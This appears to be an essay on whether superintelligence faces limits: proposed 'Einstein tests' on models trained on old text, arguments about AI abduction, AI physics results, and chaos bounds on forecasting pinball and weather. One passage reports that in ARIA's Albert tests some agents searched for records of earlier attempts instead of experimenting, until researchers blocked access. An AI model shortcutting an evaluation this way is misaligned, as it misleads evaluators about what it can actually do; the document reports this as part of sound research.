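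A reasoner with unlimited computation could probably list general relativity as a hypothesis, but three frames of a falling apple would give it almost no reason to prefer the theory to its rivals. Even the geniuses in Yudkowsky's story need new data. The second picture refutes one of their two leading theories, and the third forces a major revision of the other. This supports titotal's conclusion, that even a superintelligence needs observations suited to the question, much better than it supports the claim about the apple.

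### Training a model on the knowledge of 1911

Einstein had far more to work with than an apple, including centuries of astronomy and a mature theory of electromagnetism. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed giving a model the same starting point, by training it on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did four years later. The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that Hassabis would count a success as artificial general intelligence. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that hardly any human could pass, so the test defines superintelligence instead. He is right that failure wouldn't show a model to be less capable than an ordinary person.

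The early cutoff matters because current models have read about relativity many times. Telling a modern model to ignore later discoveries doesn't reliably work, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes in an overview of models trained on old text. Hiding the names doesn't always work either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on pairs of rival explanations, some historical and some invented, asking which one reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the original names and 48 per cent with changed names, about the same as guessing. But it still scored 100 per cent on Einstein's theory with the names changed, because it recognised the expression (1 − v²)^(-1/2).

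Michael Hla has tried something close to Hassabis's test with an even earlier cutoff. His model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text, nearly all from before 1900. He then trained it further on physics texts. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how he also used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. These included radioactive decay, the glow of hot objects and the photoelectric effect, in which light releases electrons from a metal only if its frequency is high enough.

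Hla reports that when he described such experiments to the model, it sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy. It also suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. He saw these answers as glimpses of intuition from a model too small to reason properly. The model did not produce the equations of general relativity or anything close to a working theory.

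Levine, Duvenaud and Radford built Talkie, a larger model of this kind with 13 billion parameters, and trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test because its training data runs well past 1915, when Einstein completed general relativity. They instead tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples. Its correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on old text did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly as they got larger.

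### Leaks, hints and a shortage of old books

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or an old text may have a modern introduction. Talkie's answers showed knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its developers had used a program to filter out anachronisms. They also used one of Anthropic's current models to judge Talkie's answers during later training, which could have introduced modern ideas.

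Hla's model has a similar problem. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version includes some text from after 1900, and he built a separate version to exclude it. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which he describes as the foundation for his physics models, had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Those texts may have included Max Planck's 1900 proposal that hot objects give off energy in fixed amounts, so the model's remark about light is weaker evidence of discovery than it first appears.

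Developers can look for leaks, but none of their methods can prove that a model is free of them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) provides questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer doesn't rule one out, because the model may have read about the event without being able to recall it. Another check is whether the model gives a lower probability to the words in descriptions of later events. Talkie passes this check. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a model trained on classical Chinese, found a similar drop in other models of older text, including one trained on a collection that contained the test document.

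A prompt can also reveal much of the discovery. Suppose the physics of 1900 had a thousand unexplained results, and three of them pointed towards a new theory. There are about 166 million ways to choose three results from a thousand, so whoever wrote a prompt containing the right three has already done much of the searching. For general relativity, a question about someone in a sealed, accelerating box would contain one of Einstein's most original ideas.

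Hassabis's choice of 1911 would give the model that idea too. Einstein had published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in a 1907 review article, so a complete collection of the physics of 1911 would include it. The model would still have to infer that gravity could be a curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but the model would be starting with part of Einstein's own work already done.

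The shortage of old text limits how large such a model can usefully be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Developers of modern models use ten times that much or more. Scans of old books also contain many errors. In controlled experiments, models trained on raw scans learned 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

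A small model's failure is very weak evidence about what a large one could do. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-1900's main training used about 4 × 10^20 operations. Models in the GPT-3 family needed about 50 times as many before their scores on short arithmetic problems rose sharply. We shouldn't expect a model that can't yet add reliably to rederive general relativity. If small models all score zero, forecasters also have no trend to extrapolate, as the coding forecast for GPT-4 showed. Testing easier steps that small models sometimes manage, such as explaining one anomaly, would be more informative because researchers could see whether success increases with size.

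### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the step that led Einstein to general relativity. If so, more text and parameters won't help. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction works out what follows from assumptions, induction finds general patterns in data, and abduction proposes an explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and quickly mastering deduction.

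Zahavy argues that neither could have produced general relativity. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce, because Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Mercury's orbit was the one known anomaly, and astronomers had explained it with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Such a system would probably have kept the extra planet rather than adopted a new geometry. Einstein instead imagined a man falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. Zahavy thinks this kind of discovery depends on simulating physical experience, which a system trained on text can't do.

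According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that language models can perform abduction when it means matching symptoms to a known disease, as a doctor does. But he denies that they can invent an explanation for which no words exist yet. As a remedy, he suggests models that let a machine act inside a simulated world, for example by cutting the cable of a lift and observing what happens.

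Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. He also thinks current systems could in principle catch errors like one that delayed Einstein by two years. By 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had almost found the right equations, but they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak.

Zahavy's history of the discovery also weakens his argument. Newton's gravity acted instantly across any distance, which conflicted with the physics of light, so Einstein had a reason to look for a new theory apart from any mismatch with measurements. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such a contradiction in the scientific literature. That would give it a problem to work on, even if its predictions were accurate. Choosing the right solution is much harder, but a system could propose many candidates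 and reject those that contradict known results.

The appeal to physical experience is also inconclusive. Einstein found the idea by imagining a fall, but this doesn't prove that nobody could find it another way. People have written a great deal about falling and riding in lifts, and a model may learn enough from these descriptions to reason about a new case. LeCun made a similar mistake when he assumed that no model could learn from text what happens to an object on a moving table.

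Zahavy cites early ARC puzzles as a test of abduction, but says they don't involve learning by physical action. Since he wrote, GPT-6 Astra has done very well on ARC-AGI-3, where players have to act to discover the rules. This counts against a broad claim that such systems can't form and test new explanations. It is weaker evidence about whether they could come up with theories like Einstein's, because the games' designers had already chosen a small set of rules for players to find. Zahavy's argument gives a good reason to doubt that better prediction alone leads to new theories, but it doesn't show that language models can't produce them.

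### Letting the machine ask for experiments

David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues have proposed a fuller version of the Einstein test that deals with some of these problems. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one. The system would receive only the knowledge available before the breakthrough and a carefully worded account of the problems scientists faced at the time. It could then ask a team of experts for experimental results, and the team would supply any that the science of the period could have produced. If an experiment was not feasible then, the system could design its own and the team would carry it out.

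This answers titotal's complaint about the apple, because the system could ask for a better observation. Hiding the choice of breakthrough would also make it harder for developers to train for the answer. But the committee would know the answer when it described the problem, and might unintentionally give hints. Benrimoh and colleagues recognise this danger. They leave open how long a system should have and how many discoveries it must repeat to pass.

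Researchers can avoid leaks from history by inventing the laws themselves. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes tests in which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, did this. ARIA built five virtual worlds, for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and causal relationships, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. An AI system called Albert had three to six imaginary instruments in each world and up to 24 hours to work out the rules. Copies of the same model took different roles within Albert, such as proposing hypotheses, choosing the next experiment and carrying it out.

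With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in physics, genetics or ecology, and some rules were not found by any model tested.

These figures are the best of three attempts. If a model had a 30 per cent chance of solving a world in one attempt, it would have a 66 per cent chance of solving it at least once in three. Albert also lost no marks for proposing false rules, so a model that made two false claims along with three correct ones could tie with a more careful model. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, and Rowstron and Chadha had to block access to those records.

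Even so, the results are evidence that language models can find rules they have not already read. Albert chose its own experiments and inferred rules that Rowstron and Chadha had deliberately made unlike Earth's. But each world was small, and Rowstron and Chadha had supplied instruments suited to finding the answer. Each world also had a definite answer, whereas Einstein could not be sure that a better theory existed.

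### Physics results since September 2026

Newer models are very strong at theoretical physics when someone else sets the problem. In October, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reported that Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading expert almost a day. The physicists who set the problems at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. However, the problems required known methods and did not test whether a model could produce a fundamentally new idea.

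A group that included Yale physicists found a similar weakness in older tests. They examined 250 answers that graders had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says it is "not clear yet" whether it can carry out research from beginning to end, which includes noticing something confusing and building a model to explain it.

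The most ambitious recent attempt is in quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on a new approach he had developed with extensive help from the AI Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that his theory is said to give finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinite ones, and to reproduce Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt".

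Even if the mathematics is correct, nobody can yet check the theory the way astronomers checked Einstein's. Physicists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity, as Science 2.0 points out, but no experimental evidence that favours one of them. The answer from a model that passed Hassabis's test would be easier to check, because the observations that support general relativity already exist.

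## How far ahead a perfect forecaster could see

Better instruments could supply the observations that three frames of a falling apple leave out, but in some systems no instrument can keep a forecast accurate for long. A system is chaotic if small differences in how it starts keep multiplying, so that any error in measuring the start eventually makes the forecast useless. This limits how far ahead any forecaster can predict accurately, however intelligent it is, and the limit can be calculated without knowing how the forecaster works. The limit applies even to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Its probabilities approach the true ones, but far enough ahead, even the true probabilities given everything anyone could have measured may be little better than guesswork.

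### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates such a bound for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks stand at the corners of a triangle, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. The table is flat and frictionless, so simple geometry determines the ball's path.

Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. If the disk has radius R, the ball hits it where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ. A small error db in the ball's path changes this angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap L to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

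2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

Heninger takes R as 2 centimetres and L as 5 centimetres, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. A starting error of one micrometre grows past a centimetre on the sixth bounce. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, to a nanometre, delays this only until about the tenth. A starting error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

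Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow a forecaster to predict about 22 bounces of an 80-gram pinball moving at a metre a second, not the maximum of 12 that Heninger gives. Heninger's figure assumes that nobody can fix the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width without making its velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a pinball, the limit is far smaller than an atom. If the ball's position is certain to within an atom's width, its velocity need be uncertain by only about 7 × 10^-24 metres a second. At that speed the ball would take almost half a million years to drift the width of an atom. The best compromise between position and velocity leaves an error of about 10^-17 metres, which is small enough to predict the 22 bounces.

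Twelve bounces may still be about right for a real machine, since its disks are made of vibrating atoms and aren't perfect circles at smaller scales. The correction also supports Heninger's main point, because starting with an error about ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than people can. To predict it to within a centimetre, the system would need the starting position to within about 26 nanometres. AI Impacts, the research group that published his essay, adds that a forecaster may still be able to predict the statistics of a chaotic motion. For example, it might predict how often the ball escapes within ten bounces, but not whether it will escape this time.

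### Where the two-week limit comes from

The best-known limit of this kind applies to weather forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere and extrapolated to a limit of about two weeks. Lorenz (1975) reported that errors in later models generally doubled every two to four days, and grew more slowly as the forecast approached guesswork.

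If errors double every three days, halving the starting error always adds three days to the forecast, just as measuring the pinball five times more precisely always adds another bounce. A constant doubling time therefore sets no fixed limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect one in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). In his model, errors in small motions double faster than errors in large ones, and they spread from small scales to large. He estimated that forecasters could predict individual cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

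An invented example shows why this sets a limit. Suppose that removing all errors down to a certain scale allows a forecast of seven days. Removing those at the next scale down adds three and a half days, the next adds one and three-quarters, and each further scale adds half as much as the one before. The total never passes 14 days, however many scales the forecaster measures perfectly. Meteorologists often reserve the phrase "butterfly effect" for this faster growth from ever smaller disturbances, though many people use it for any sensitivity to small changes.

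The argument for a limit depends on small motions having enough energy. Hakim (2025) explains in lecture slides that energy falls gently at smaller scales, which implies a limit of about 14 days, and that the steeper fall at large scales implies no limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to Lorenz's model, which is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a kind of turbulence with the gentler fall in energy.

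More realistic simulations give similar answers. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), ran ICON, a conventional physics-based model, from slightly different starting conditions. As they shrank the differences to a thousandth of the uncertainty in current forecasts, the forecast range increased but levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The figure depends on how much error a user will tolerate, and all the runs began on the same date in June 2021. Other simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

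### Fitting a forecast to a known outcome

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. Given the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours earlier, GraphCast predicts the state six hours ahead. It can repeat this step to extend the forecast as far as the user wants.

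The researchers chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each, they ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, and calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then gradually extending the period to 14 days. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the period to 32 days.

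At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error on average than ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and the worst case improved by 77 per cent. Vonich and Hakim measured longer-range skill by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average. This stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days in the longer runs. The changes to the starting conditions were about as large as the typical errors in weather records.

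Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather for the rest of June to adjust the starting conditions for 1 June. Voosen (2025) reports in *30-day forecast?* that experts were cautious about the result. Vonich and Hakim present it as proof that suitable starting conditions exist, and say that finding them in real time is still an open problem.

In a chaotic system, knowing the outcome can reveal a great deal about the starting state. Someone who sees where a pinball goes on its twelfth bounce can work out its starting position to about the width of an atom. With the weather, adjusting the starting state in hindsight can also make up for events that no one could have foreseen. Suppose a thunderstorm on the third day shifts the jet stream on the tenth. A researcher who knows where the jet stream ended up can look for a slight change to the starting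 winds that makes GraphCast put it there, even though the storm caused the shift. Finding a starting state that produces an accurate forecast therefore doesn't show that better measurements would have revealed that state.

The forecasts fitted to only 14 days stayed better than the ordinary ones until almost day 30, but this may not show real foresight, because they had used the actual weather of day 14. In the longer runs, the error at day 15 was about the same as an ordinary forecast's at day five. From that point, we would expect any forecast to have roughly another two weeks of declining skill.

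Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model built by Huawei, to check whether the adjustments corrected the weather record or only compensated for GraphCast's faults. Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day. Part of the difference may be because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times and has no input for vertical wind. On average, the adjustments also strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which other evidence suggests ERA5 underestimates. But applying only the average adjustment reduced the error by 1 to 2 per cent, so nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

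*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, weakens their original interpretation. They left the starting conditions unchanged and made small changes to GraphCast itself, again fitted to the known outcome. Over ten days this cut the error by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for adjusting the starting conditions. Allowing a different change to the model for each day cut it by 87 per cent. Fitting to the known outcome can evidently improve the forecast by a similar amount whether or not it corrects the actual source of the error.

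Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The benefit to GraphCast fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14 to 21 per cent. This suggests that much of the original gain was specific to GraphCast. They write that their results with daily changes to the model raise "uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day forecasts, and that they can't yet say where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

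### Weather models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast is chaotic, with errors that double about once a day after the first few days. If errors of every size grew at that rate, making the starting state a thousand times more accurate would always add about ten days to the forecast. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, and none reproduced the much faster growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Results from several implied that there was no limit to how far ahead a forecast could reach. GraphCast did show a limit of about 15 days, but it came from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Theory predicts that early errors grow mainly where rain is falling, which happened in the physics model but not in GraphCast.

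Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested the idea on a simplified system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data did show rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

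The four official versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and has no butterfly effect. The version that moves one hour at a time shows error growth resembling the butterfly effect and is useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop comes from ordinary mistakes accumulating, because the one-hour version feeds its own output back in 24 times for each day it forecasts. The experiment on the simplified system is better evidence because the researchers knew the true equations.

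A model can forecast well because it has learned the average effect of small motions without learning how quickly errors in them grow. That makes it a poor guide to how predictable the atmosphere is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past. A physics model run backwards quickly breaks down, because friction and mixing in the real atmosphere destroy information about earlier states.

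Vonich and Hakim, who compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, interpret the missing growth differently. They argue that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than the theory assumes. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already suggested that errors at large scales often limit forecasts. That may well be true of today's forecasts, but the ultimate limit could still hold. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their current size.

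The 30-day result doesn't refute the two-week limit, because the method used the outcome and GraphCast lacks the error growth that the limit depends on. But the two-week limit is an estimate from imperfect models, unlike the pinball bound, which follows from geometry. A forecaster could refute the two-week limit by repeatedly predicting the large-scale weather 25 days ahead, using only information available at the start.

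### Acting without a long forecast

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence draws a broader conclusion from limits like these. He argues that uncertainty accumulates as a forecast reaches further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps, and that this places "a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions" (quoted in Kaj Sotala, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, 2016).

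Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that people may be far from them. He cites a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best, known as superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. The other volunteers therefore can't have been at the limit of prediction.

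This evidence covers questions about the next year or so. In an earlier study of long-term political forecasts, Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala also quotes, thought such forecasts were impossible. They pointed out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. People may therefore be close to the limit of what can be forecast for some questions and far from it for others. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) makes a similar distinction about individuals, whose behaviour is predictable in some respects even long in advance.

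Lawrence's argument also assumes that good decisions require long forecasts. A pinball player who could measure the ball's position to within a micrometre after every bounce, and nudge it back onto the intended path, would need to predict only one bounce ahead. The error would grow to only about five micrometres before each correction, so the player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely.

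Real players avoid the disks because they can't reach the ball there. Heninger observes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* says that control usually looks like this. Another commenter, on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argues that intelligence means acting to bring about intended results, and that even a system built only to answer questions could influence events through its answers. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would apply equally to people, yet people carry out plans in a chaotic world all the time.

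These replies refute the claim that chaos makes great intelligence useless, but they don't remove the limit on tasks where steering is impossible. Someone who wants to know whether it will rain in London in six weeks can't steer the weather, and hiring a tent would prepare them for rain without predicting it. Steering also becomes harder when someone else wants the situation to be unpredictable. Heninger notes that some pinball ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and guesses that designers added this to make the game chaotic again. A weaker opponent might also add chaos deliberately. In his match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo preferred quiet positions because complications in Go favour the better calculator. But if a situation is so chaotic that neither side can calculate it, the better calculator loses much of that advantage.
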